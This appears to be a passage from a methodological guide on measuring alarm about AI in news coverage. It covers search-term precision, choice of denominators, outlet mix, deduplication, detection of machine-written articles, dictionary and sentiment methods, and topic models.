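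Searching for "AI" alone gives poor precision. In Italian, "ai" means "to the", and many search engines ignore capitals. AI is also Air India's airline code, and news stories about the airline's crash in Ahmedabad in June 2025 gave the flight number as AI 171. The search would collect those stories, and because they mention deaths, warnings and investigations, a keyword-based measure of alarm would jump that month, especially in Indian newspapers. Excluding every article that contains "Air India" would remove the crash stories but also any article about the airline's use of AI. It is safer to keep doubtful articles at first and remove the false hits after reading a sample.

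Some relevant articles never use the obvious search terms. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) looked for fact checks by the British organisation Full Fact in which AI might have played a part in the claim. Researchers searched for "AI", "artificial" and similar words, removed false hits by hand, and used Full Fact's internal records to add articles that never explicitly mentioned AI. The final set of 112 articles was small enough to handle this way. With 100,000 articles, researchers can do the same only for a sample, but they can use it to estimate how much the query misses.

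Articles that mention AI only in passing are a subtler problem. A profile of a mayor may mention that the mayor's daughter works in AI. The article matches the query but isn't about AI, so it is unlikely to express alarm about it. As AI spreads into ordinary life, such mentions become more common, and the share of "AI articles" that express alarm falls even if people are just as worried as before. Filtering can remove a large part of a corpus. Piper and Pearman went from 48,201 articles to 8,924.

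One common filter uses only the top of each article. *Event Registry data*, a methodological note by the OECD, describes assigning AI news to a policy area only if a relevant concept appears in the title or abstract. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian protest coverage, kept just the first 100 words of each article, on the grounds that reporters put the essentials first. This works for deciding what an article is about but is risky for coding frames, because a reporter may describe a new product in the opening and quote a critic 600 words later. A study of AI risk can use the opening to select articles, but its coders should read the whole text.

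Vocabulary also changes. A query written in 2018 might search for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but miss an article that refers only to ChatGPT or "chatbots". Suppose the query from the example above still finds 900 of the 1,000 relevant articles in 2021, but only 1,800 of 3,000 in 2025. Coverage has tripled, but the number of articles found has only doubled. The missed articles probably also differ from the ones found. If technology reporters adopt new words sooner than political reporters, the corpus will gradually overrepresent political coverage.

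For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) listed the most common phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and picked 31 relevant ones by hand as search terms. They then did the same with 2,724 articles about AI failures, which gave them nine more. Those failures dated from January 2017 to June 2023, but the study covered news up to October 2024, so the nine extra terms could not reflect newer vocabulary. *MediaGraph* revised its phrases over several rounds of collecting and reading articles. It used partly different lists for the protests of 2020–21 and those of 2024, which makes sense when the demands have changed, but the two queries may not have had equal recall. For a trend in AI coverage, the best default is to add every new term to a single query and rerun it over all years. Product names need care because "Gemini" also matches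 horoscopes and "Claude" also matches articles about Claude Monet.

If a search for articles about AI danger requires words such as "terrifying" or "doom", it selects articles partly by their framing and inflates the share that are alarmed. The search terms should name the danger, such as "extinction" or "job losses", and include the words that sceptics use for it.

Researchers can estimate a query's precision by reading 200 random hits. Recall takes more work, because they have to find articles the query missed. They can read everything that a few outlets published on randomly chosen days, or run a much broader query and read a sample of the extra results. They have to do both checks separately for each year, because they can't tell much about whether a query got worse from its average performance over a decade.

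### Three denominators

The figures below are invented. The counts in the upper part of the table produce all three percentages in the lower part.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI articles | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| AI-risk articles | 250 | 800 |
| Alarmed articles | 100 | 200 |
| Alarmed share of all articles | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Alarmed share of AI articles | 5% | 5% |
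| Alarmed share of AI-risk articles | 40% | 25% |

Depending on the denominator, alarm doubled, stayed flat or fell by more than a third. As in the earlier example of April and May, alarm's share of all articles measures how often readers come across it, and its share of AI-risk articles measures its prevalence in that coverage. Its share of AI articles measures how large a part it plays in all coverage of the technology, including product reviews and business news. A headline that "AI coverage is growing more alarmed" could be based on any of these shares, but here only one of them supports it.

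Each denominator has a weakness. The total number of articles depends on what a newspaper prints besides AI, so if it closes its sports section, the AI share rises. The number of AI articles depends heavily on passing mentions. The number of AI-risk articles depends on a judgement about what counts as discussing a danger, and if the query gets better at finding mild discussions, the alarmed share falls. Publishing these three counts alongside the number of alarmed articles takes one small table and lets readers calculate whichever share they need.

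### When the mix of outlets changes

Suppose a corpus has two outlets. In the first, 10 percent of AI articles express alarm, and in the second, 2 percent do. If each outlet supplies half of the AI articles, the overall rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percent. If the first outlet's share of the articles grows to 80 percent, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent. The overall rate has risen by two-fifths, although neither outlet has changed how it writes.

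Whether 8.4 percent is misleading depends on why the mix changed. If the first outlet really did publish more about AI, then alarm really did take up a larger part of the coverage. If the database merely began to collect more of that outlet's articles, the rise is an artefact. Many cases are mixed, and a researcher can then split the change into two parts:

change in total = sum of (change in outlet's weight × its average alarmed share) + sum of (outlet's average weight × change in its alarmed share)

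An outlet's weight is its share of the corpus, and each average is the mean of the two years' values. If the first outlet's alarmed share also rises, from 10 to 12 percent, while the second's stays at 2, the total rises 4 points, from 6 percent to 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 percent. The changing mix accounts for 0.3 × 11 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 points, and the first outlet's own change for 0.65 × 2 = 1.3. About two-thirds of the apparent trend therefore comes from the mix.

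A simpler safeguard is to follow a fixed panel of outlets and hold their weights constant. This keeps changes in the mix of outlets from distorting the trend, but it leaves out any outlet that started or closed during the period, which matters if much of the debate has moved to new AI newsletters. The mix of articles can also change within an outlet. If a newspaper starts running more opinion columns about AI and columnists are more alarmed than reporters, its overall level of alarm will rise even if both groups write as before. *Reap the Wild Wind* restricted its corpus to news and editorial sections, and it would help a framing study to chart the two separately.

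### Copies, paywalls and languages

When a news agency publishes a story, dozens of newspapers may print it. Suppose 20 of 100 separately written articles about AI danger are alarmed, and 50 newspapers print the same alarmed article. The corpus then contains 149 items, 69 of them alarmed, so the copies raise the alarmed share from 20 percent to 46 percent. Counting copies makes sense for a study of what readers could have seen, ideally with weights for each newspaper's audience. A study of how journalists frame AI should count each article once.

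Editors change headlines and cut endings, so looking for identical texts misses many copies. A better method breaks each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures how many of the shorter article's runs also occur in the longer one. A cut-down agency story will score close to 100 percent, while two reporters' accounts of the same hearing will share little beyond quotations. Deduplication should remove only copied text. The GDELT check treated two records as duplicates if they had the same participants, event type and place within 24 hours. That rule is reasonable for counting events, but a framing study needs to keep both of two columns that draw opposite conclusions from the same event, and the rule could delete one of them.

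Paywalls remove articles less visibly. Allaham and colleagues collected 921,057 links through GDELT from outlets in six countries and kept the 178,172 that led to recognised news sites. Their software could retrieve only 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5 percent, because the rest were no longer available or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. As they acknowledge, the sample reflects news that is free to read. Free and paid outlets may well frame AI differently, and if more outlets adopt paywalls every year, the mix will drift in the way described above.

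The longer a researcher waits to collect online news, the more articles will have disappeared. The GDELT Project's *The Incredibly Short Lifespan of an Online News Article* reports that around 7 to 14 percent of the articles the project monitors are gone after two months. A researcher who collects five years of news in one go will therefore miss more articles from the early years, probably with the largest losses from outlets that closed or rebuilt their websites.

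Most corpora also lean towards English. In Media Cloud, 44 percent of the stories are in English. The archive includes Chinese articles, but its search does not properly support languages written in logographic characters. That is a serious gap for a study of AI, because so much of the industry is in China. In GDELT, ten countries supply 51.7 percent of the events. Allaham and colleagues included India, but only its English-language press, which a minority of Indians read. Translating the query is a first step, since German newspapers write "KI" and French and Spanish ones write "IA".

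Translating the articles has become cheap. According to DigitalToday, GDELT announced in February 2026 that it had used AI to translate about 3 million television news broadcasts spanning 25 years for roughly $75,000. Inconsistent translation can change a keyword count, for example if the German word *Gefahr* becomes "danger" in one article and "risk" in the next, so coders should check a sample in the original language.

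### Articles written by machines

Some of the articles in a recent corpus are written wholly or partly by AI. The best evidence on newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, labelled 9.1 percent of them as AI-generated (5.2 percent) or mixed (3.9 percent), and the rest as human-written. The detector can't show whether AI drafted passages of a mixed article or polished passages a reporter had written.

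False alarms can explain very little of this. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, too early for hardly any of them to have been written with ChatGPT. Missed and borderline cases are harder to rule out. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4 percent of the articles that Pangram called human-written but on only 78.4 percent of those that Pangram called AI-generated, perhaps because the two detectors treat mixed text differently.

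For a framing study, the average of 9 percent matters less than how unevenly AI use is spread:

| Articles, summer 2025 | Share with detected AI use |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| English | 8.0% |
| Other languages | 31.0% |

Coverage of AI falls largely under science and technology, one of the topics with the most machine writing. Opinion pages also need checking. Russell and colleagues used ProQuest to collect 44,803 opinion articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The share with detected AI use rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025, mostly in pieces by guest contributors such as politicians and executives. The researchers also checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers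 by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers would rarely know about it.

According to AI News Audit's *Updates*, in June 2026 the team added articles published up to 12 June, bringing the opinion collection to 53,138, and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram. The update gives no new overall percentage, so the figure of about 9 percent for summer 2025 is still the latest. Rescoring the old articles was right, because otherwise an improvement in the detector could have been mistaken for a change in newspapers.

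Estimates of AI writing on the wider web differ mainly because they use different denominators. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite analyzed 55,400 web addresses and found that around half of new online articles since early 2025 have been primarily AI-generated. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 9 percent of a random sample of English-language web pages from June 2026. Pew's sample includes many pages older than ChatGPT, while Graphite's figure covers only new articles. The match between Pew's 9 percent and the newspaper audit's is a coincidence. A researcher who scrapes the open web for recent articles about AI should expect far more machine writing than one who uses a licensed archive of national newspapers.

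Machine writing could distort a trend if chatbots tend to frame AI danger in a particular way. Suppose, as an extreme case, that chatbots always produce pragmatic articles and human writers do so half the time. With AI use at 16.1 percent, the pragmatic share would be 58 percent instead of 50. At the 1.7 percent found in large newspapers, it would be just under 51 percent. But in newspapers owned by Boone Newsmedia, where the detector flagged 67.7 percent of science and technology articles, it would reach 84 percent. Studies of national newspapers can probably ignore the problem for now, but studies of local ones should calculate their trends with and without the flagged articles.

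## Counting keywords, dictionary terms and sentiment

The simplest way to label a large corpus is to count words. Counting takes very little time or money, and anyone with the same articles and word list will get the same numbers. But an article can use a word without the frame it suggests, or express the frame in words that aren't on the list.

### Term shares

A term share is the fraction of texts from a given period that contain a term. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) used Media Cloud to compare coverage of AI and climate change in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 percent of stories mentioned AI, about 2 percent mentioned climate change, and about 0.05 percent mentioned both.

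If mentions of the two subjects were independent, 10 percent of the climate stories would also mention AI, or 0.2 percent of all stories. That is four times what Simon found. Journalists therefore seem to cover the subjects separately, despite the heated debate about AI's energy use. Wording may explain part of the gap, because a story about a data centre's emissions might not contain the phrase "climate change".

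Other counts show how much a term's share depends on the choice of outlets. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports a search by the media watchdog FAIR, which found "climate change" in 1.3 percent of stories from 248 American outlets in 2025, almost 32 percent less than in 2024. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), which tracks news sources around the world, puts the fall at 14 percent, so climate coverage clearly fell, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

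Simon's 10 percent includes every passing mention of AI, so it doesn't measure how often articles discuss danger. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted only articles from *The Wall Street Journal* that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "threat", "worry" and "crisis". These articles rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025.

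That may not be a 25-fold rise in coverage of AI risk, because the two words could be anywhere in the article. One story about Harvard's endowment matched because it mentioned government threats to universities and, separately, MIT's reference to beneficial uses of AI. Shen sorted the matching articles into 18 topics and reviewed the 20 most typical of each. Only 165 of the 360 substantively discussed a harm from AI. In two topics full of stock-market vocabulary, 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 did. These articles weren't a random sample, so they don't give the query's precision, but they suggest that a large part of the 7.70 percent isn't about AI risk.

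The errors could also create a false trend. Suppose half of all articles in a newspaper contain some risk word, whatever their subject. If the share that mentions AI grows from 1 to 15 percent, the share that mentions AI and contains a risk word will grow from about 0.5 to 7.5 percent, even if nobody writes anything new about the dangers of AI.

### Phrase queries built from examples

*Mainframes*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used a stricter method. Researchers started with one frame, "AI Competition", which presents AI development as a race between countries or companies, and looked for it in more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They also recorded whether each article used the frame to call for change, used it to explain the world, or criticised it. A keyword search can't separate use from criticism,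 because an article that attacks the phrase "AI arms race" also contains it.

Annotators also labelled about 10,000 articles from LexisNexis. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues drew on that work to write search queries for the Competition frame and three others (*Contending Frames*, 2021). They ran the queries on 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources, published from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and 3,207 of those (2.6 percent) used at least one of the four frames.

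| Frame | Main idea | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles | Share in 2020 | Peak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development is a race | 1,702 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour | 688 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates enormous wealth | 670 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons select targets without human supervision | 480 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2015 |

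The counts add up to 3,540 because an article with two frames counts twice.

For the Competition frame, a mention of AI had to fall within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". This rule excludes articles like the one about Harvard, but it also misses genuine cases, such as "an arms race between Washington and Beijing over artificial intelligence", where 37 characters separate the two terms.

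The Killer Robots query was looser, and most of its phrases could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI. They included "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war", but also "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so an article about extinction caused by a superintelligent system could count as Killer Robots. This frame was almost as common as Competition in 2015 and the rarest of the four by 2020, but we can't tell from the decline whether writers lost interest in weapons, extinction or both. Reading the list of terms before reusing a published query helps because a category's name may not describe everything the query matches.

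### What a low share means

Imbrie and colleagues write that more than 95 percent of AI articles used none of these frames "or any identifiable frame", and suggest that policymakers may therefore have room to shape the debate. The 2.6 percent figure only weakly supports that suggestion.

The queries probably missed about as many articles as they found. The team checked a sample of 250 articles and found six that should have matched but hadn't. If the same rate (2.4 percent) holds for all 122,360 unmatched articles, the queries missed about 2,900. Because the sample was so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,100 to 6,300. Including the missed articles would put a central estimate of the share closer to 5 percent than to 2.6 percent.

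Hand coding also suggests that the query undercounts the Competition frame. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) reports that annotators found the frame in 649 of the 9,984 AI articles in CSET's LexisNexis sample, or 6.5 percent, nearly five times the share that the query found. The two sets of articles differ, so the query's errors may not explain the whole gap. But the annotation rules also covered wordings that a short list of terms would miss, such as "China is outpacing other countries in the development of 5G today", which contains neither "AI" nor any of the listed competition words.

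The overall share also depends on which articles are in the denominator. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 percent of the AI articles, while *The New York Times* supplied about 3 percent. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* were missing. Based on the published counts, PR Newswire used a frame about twice per 100 AI articles and *The New York Times* about eight times. A company announcing a product with "AI-powered" features has little reason to discuss killer robots, so the press releases lower the overall share.

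The nine-year total also depends heavily on 2020. That year's 728 Competition articles were 1.3 percent of its AI articles, which implies about 56,000 AI articles, or nearly half of the whole set. Imbrie and colleagues didn't adjust for changes in which sources LexisNexis carried, but they report that their main conclusions don't depend on including outlets that appear only in 2020.

Finally, an article without these four frames may well have another. The team notes that the unmatched articles it checked generally used some other frame, advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing. The low share shows that explicit talk of races, robots, mass unemployment and gold rushes was rare in this pool of texts, but not that the other texts were neutral or that readers had yet to form a view.

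### Risk dictionaries

In this kind of research, a dictionary is a list of words grouped by category. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, built one for four "data risks" after a close reading of 180 articles. They applied it to 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. To exclude articles that mentioned AI only in passing, they required an AI term to appear at least twice in the body or once in the title or short description.

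| Data risk | Examples of terms | Articles | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | discrimination, racism, sexism | 931 | 30% |
| Surveillance | privacy, privacy intrusion | 756 | 24% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | cyber-attack, cyber-crime | 621 | 20% |
| Information disorder | fake news, misinformation | 279 | 9% |

At least one of the four risks appeared in 1,761 articles, or 57 percent of the corpus, although the paper gives 54.9. Data bias appeared in 30 percent of the corpus, but a chart in the paper shows 56.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the number of articles that mention any of the four risks. Reading the chart's figure as a share of all AI coverage would make data bias seem almost twice as prominent as it was.

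Nguyen and Hekman tested the method better than most. Two people coded 210 random articles, and agreement among the coders and the software was 0.82 (Krippendorff's alpha). The dictionary is therefore reasonably good at detecting whether an article mentions these risks, but it can't show what the article says about them. A report that an AI hiring tool reduces discrimination would count towards data bias, just like a report that the tool discriminates.

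The choice of categories also limits the findings. The authors conclude that coverage became more critical over the decade, with more references to risk and a more negative tone. But the dictionary has no category for job loss, loss of control or extinction, so its rising counts can't show whether the press grew more worried about those dangers.

The list of AI terms needs as much care as the list of risks. Shen matched "AI" only in capitals, to exclude the surname Ai and web addresses, and left out "LLM" because it also stands for a law degree. Allaham and colleagues used a much broader list of 40 terms, including "virtual reality" and "weapons system". A corpus built that way could include a story about an ordinary missile, which would add many alarming words unrelated to AI.

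### Sentiment scores

Sentiment software usually begins with a dictionary in which each word has a positive or negative value. If "breakthrough" scores +2 and "disaster" −3, the sentence "The breakthrough could end in disaster" scores −1. VADER, a widely used program, adds rules for features such as negation and emphasis, and converts the total to a scale from −1 to +1.

The researcher must then decide what counts as positive. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) sets the positive threshold at 0.05 for VADER. For the NRC lexicon, which links words to emotions, it counts joy and trust as positive, and sadness, anger, disgust and fear as negative. This grouping is sensible for measuring general sentiment, but it would put fear of AI and anger at a chief executive in the same category.

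Researchers still have to define their categories when they use a language model. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to score science news, and the model labelled more articles positive when the prompt didn't define the categories.

Averages can also make small differences look important. Nguyen and Hekman found mean scores of 0.32 for *Gizmodo*, 0.08 for *Wired*, −0.02 for *The Guardian* and −0.15 for *The New York Times*. These differences are statistically significant, but scores within each outlet typically varied by about 0.8 to 1.2 around the mean, so an article's outlet is a poor predictor of its tone.

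### An index of AI anxiety

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, argue that classifying AI coverage as positive or negative misses what matters about it. They cite an *El País* headline, "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", whose sentiment even a human reader would struggle to name. They set out instead to measure "AI anxiety", the unease caused by presenting AI as an autonomous and opaque alien force.

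Their corpus was 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They built the index in four steps:

1. They measured features of each headline, such as whether AI was the grammatical agent, whether it had a human verb, and whether the headline mentioned a negative scenario or used pronouns or words of uncertainty. Fewer named people and places counted as more anxiety.
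2. They dropped five features that fitted poorly with the rest, which left nine, and put these on a common scale.
3. They applied principal component analysis, a method that replaces variables that rise and fall together with a smaller number of combined scores. This gave three scores per headline.
4. They added the three scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59 percent overall, with a 61.41 percent rise in regional newspapers and a 6.82 percent fall in national ones. Ordinary sentiment analysis of the same headlines showed a 58.84 percent increase in negative sentiment, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

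The index is too weak to support firm conclusions about the split between regional and national papers. Its omega, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.587, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. Some regional papers also had very few headlines before ChatGPT. The percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 2 to 3 is 50 percent, but adding 5 to every score would make it a rise from 7 to 8, or 14 percent.

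The index is also a poor guide to alarmed framing, though it may be a fair guide to breathless headlines. "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" should score high on several features because it has AI as the agent, a human verb, a pronoun, the future tense and a question mark. "Scientists warn of human extinction from AI" has few of the features apart from the negative scenario.

Comparing a word-based index with outside measures would help show what it captures. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared its word-based index of business uncertainty with two established uncertainty indices and with stock market volatility, and concluded that the index captured uncertainty among firms but little of the kind that comes from financial markets. For AI anxiety, the natural comparison is with readers' reactions to the headlines, which Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge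 their study does not cover.

### Finding the words typical of a period

All these methods require the researcher to choose the words in advance. The log-odds ratio instead compares two sets of texts and ranks the words that distinguish them. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used US Senate speeches about abortion to show why simpler rankings fail. Ranking words by the difference in how often each party used them put common words such as "the" and "to" near the top, while ranking them by the ratio of the two parties' odds put rare words there. For example, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

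Their remedy is to divide the log-odds ratio by its own uncertainty. A simple version for comparing two periods is:

odds of a word = (its count + 0.5) / (count of all other words + 0.5)

log-odds ratio = ln(odds in later period) − ln(odds in earlier period)

z = log-odds ratio / √(1/(later count + 0.5) + 1/(earlier count + 0.5))

Adding 0.5 prevents division by zero when a word is missing from one period. Here are invented counts from two 100,000-word sets of articles about AI danger.

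| Word | Earlier | Later | Difference | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 6,100 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Coxon | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.57 | 1.7 |
| extinction | 20 | 80 | 60 | 1.37 | 5.5 |

"The" has the largest difference and "Coxon" the largest ratio, but "extinction" has by far the largest z. Researchers usually treat a z above about 2 as more than chance. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, around 500 would fall outside −2 to 2 by chance, so the ranking matters more than the cut-off. Monroe and colleagues replace the 0.5 with values based on how common each word is in a larger body of speech, which pulls the scores of words like "the" closer to zero.

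The formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence. If one long essay used "extinction" 60 times, the z would still be 5.5, even though only one writer had changed the subject. Counting the articles that contain the word, rather than its total uses, is a simple way to guard against this. The resulting list is useful for finding new dictionary terms, but the words still have to be checked in context, because the counts don't show whether the people writing "extinction" feared the idea or mocked it.

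### Sentences that defeat word counts

These invented sentences show the commonest errors. The last column applies the codebook described earlier.

| Sentence | Words likely to match | What a coder would record |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no risk that AI will wipe out humanity." | risk, wipe out | Dismissive about extinction |
| "The minister mocked campaigners who say AI could cause human extinction." | extinction | Minister dismissive, campaigners unframed |
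| "Be very afraid: the terrifying chatbot has learned to order pizza." | afraid, terrifying | Dismissive about an unspecified catastrophe |
| "The carmaker's AI safety system brakes for pedestrians." | AI safety | No danger |
| "Fears of weak AI demand wiped billions off chip shares." | fears, wiped | No danger |
| "Governments must halt the training of larger models before it is too late." | none | Alarmed about an unspecified catastrophe |

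A rule that reverses the meaning of any danger word soon after "no" or "not" will catch some negations, but it will miss "Nobody who understands the technology believes that it poses a risk", because nine words separate "nobody" from "risk".

Quotation and irony distort a trend more, because they probably increase along with real alarm. When a warning about extinction spreads widely, other writers report it, rebut it and joke about it. Nearly all of them repeat its vocabulary, so a dictionary method would count the rebuttals and jokes as more alarm.

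"AI safety" is a problematic keyword because its meaning varies with the writer and the year. It can refer to a car's brakes, to protecting children from chatbots or to preventing human extinction. It also appears in the names of laws and institutions. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, routine news about the same body stopped adding to the count for "AI safety". Researchers can limit these problems by removing official names and reading a sample of the remaining uses from each year.

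Share prices mainly affect the tone of coverage. Financial journalists use words such as "fear", "plunge" and "bloodbath" for ordinary market falls, so a bad month for technology stocks can look like a sharp rise in dread about AI. Charting business pages separately helps isolate this effect. A comparison corpus from the same outlets can show whether news in general has become more negative.

Before language models, researchers judged automatic methods mainly by how well the results agreed with human readers, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Word counts, like search queries, need to be checked against human readers separately for each year. If 80 percent of matches are correct in 2019 and 50 percent in 2026, and the raw count doubles, the number of correct matches has grown by only a quarter.

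## Finding frames with topic models, word embeddings and frame semantics

A word list captures only the terms the researcher thought to include. Topic models and word embeddings instead group words by how they occur in the corpus, and the researcher then decides what each group means. Frame semantics also uses grammar to identify who warns whom about what. None of these methods labels a text as dismissive, alarmed or pragmatic, so the main question is how closely each one can approximate those labels.

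### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Here are two invented topics for a corpus with only five distinct words.

| Word | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| extinction | 40% | 0% |
| control | 30% | 10% |
| job | 5% | 40% |
| wage | 5% | 30% |
| company | 20% | 20% |

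Suppose an article is 70 percent topic A and 30 percent topic B. The chance that any given word in it is "job" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155. In general:

probability of a word in an article = sum over topics of (topic's share of the article × word's probability in the topic)

In practice nobody knows the shares or the table, so the software starts from the word counts of all the articles and searches for topics and shares that would make those counts likely. It returns numbered lists of words, which a person then has to name, for example "loss of control" for topic A and "job loss" for topic B.

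Treating each text as a mixture of topics suits newspapers because, as Shen points out, one article about an AI data centre can discuss investment, electricity and employment. Some newer methods don't use mixtures. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) notes that BERTopic, which groups texts by similarity of meaning, puts each text in a single topic. An article about both job loss and extinction would then count towards only one of them.

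### Letting topics vary with date and outlet

LDA ignores when and where an article appeared. A researcher can average the topic shares by year afterwards, but *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) argues against comparing groups of texts this way, because LDA assumes that the texts are interchangeable. The study instead fitted AI research papers with a structural topic model, in which a topic's share can depend on facts about the text, in this case its year and whether it was a journal article or a conference paper.

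Take a model with two topics, extinction and everything else. The software might estimate this rule (the numbers are invented):

score = −2 + 0.2 × (years since 2020) + 0.5 if the outlet is a tabloid

typical share of extinction = e^score / (1 + e^score)

The typical share rises from 12 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2026 in a broadsheet, and from 18 to 43 percent in a tabloid. Because tabloids have their own term, adding more of them to the database should not inflate the estimated effect of the year. But the rule assumes a steady rise, so it would smooth over a sudden jump. A researcher who expects jumps can give each period its own level, as *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects* (2026) did for three eras of inaugural addresses.

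Date and outlet can also affect a topic's wording. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) distinguishes "prevalence" covariates, which affect what topics appear in a text, from "content" covariates, which affect how the text conveys them. If writers on job loss moved from "automation" to "AI agents", a content covariate for the year could help keep both vocabularies in one topic.

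*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes a version of the topic model that first estimates each text's topics from its metadata, then corrects the estimate using the text's words. A headline has few words to correct the estimate, so headlines from the same month and outlet will look more alike than they really are.

### Why a topic is not yet a frame

LDA and structural topic models ignore word order, so they must assign the same topics to "Extinction is a risk, not a fantasy" and "Extinction is a fantasy, not a risk". The two sentences contain the same words, but only the second is dismissive.

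Even with longer texts, a topic usually corresponds to a subject rather than a frame. *OpenFraming* (2020) notes that in coverage of Covid-19, a topic about economic consequences matches a frame that communication researchers already use, but it is debatable whether a topic about the sports industry is a frame at all. *Framing in the Presence of Supporting Data* (2024) objects more generally that a distribution over words can't show how a writer presents an issue.

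There is also a little direct evidence from *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (2020), in which two graduate students compared two sets of labels for 60 articles about abortion, immigration and gun control. One set came from a version of LDA that the researchers steered, and the other from the study's own model, which learned from examples of finer-grained frames. The students' judgments favoured the frame model for 49 of the 60 articles. The test was small and the model's designers ran it, but the gap is wide.

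Anthis and colleagues cite other social scientists who see topic models as a good match for framing theory. That seems plausible when a frame has its own vocabulary. If alarmed articles use "moratorium" and "ban" while pragmatic ones use "audit" and "standard", a topic model could partly separate them. Dismissive framing is the hardest to identify, as it is with word counts, because rebuttals use the same vocabulary as warnings.

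### The number of topics and the luck of the run

The researcher has to choose the number of topics. With too few, extinction may share a topic with AI regulation, and coverage of a new law will look like a surge of talk about extinction. With too many, extinction may be split across several topics, each showing only part of the trend.

Shen tried 16 numbers of topics, from 10 to 40, and fitted each model five times from different random starting points. Three scores guided the choice:

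- Coherence is high when a topic's top words tend to occur in similar contexts.
- Diversity is high when different topics have different top words.
- Stability is high when runs from different starting points produce similar topics.

The model with eighteen topics was the most stable, and its coherence was only 0.004 below the best score. Shen then used the run that most resembled the other four.

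Other researchers have chosen very different numbers of topics. Anthis and colleagues write that LDA models typically lose coherence as the number of topics reaches 10 to 20. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* used 150 in a structural topic model. Research papers have a more specialised vocabulary than newspapers, which may be why they support more topics. Coherence scores measure how tidy the topics are, and even a perfectly coherent topic about extinction can mix warnings with mockery.

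Random starting points matter because they affect which of many good solutions the software settles on. The numbering of the topics is also arbitrary. In *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects*, the researchers could tell only by reading the typical words that topic 2 of the structural topic model matched topic 1 of the paper's main model. Anyone measuring a trend with a topic model should find the matching topic in several runs, with different numbers of topics, and chart all the lines together. If talk of extinction rises in one run out of ten and stays flat in the others, the rise probably comes from the software. Refitting the model each year to include new articles can also change the figures for old ones.

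### Reading the articles behind a topic

A list of top words is weak evidence of what a topic is about. One of Shen's topics combined jobs and employees with patients and health, and another combined data centres with drugs, so Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles of each topic. An article passed if its title clearly named a harm from AI, or if at least one full paragraph explained how AI creates or increases one. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied the same rule separately, and Shen reviewed the disagreements and made the final decisions.

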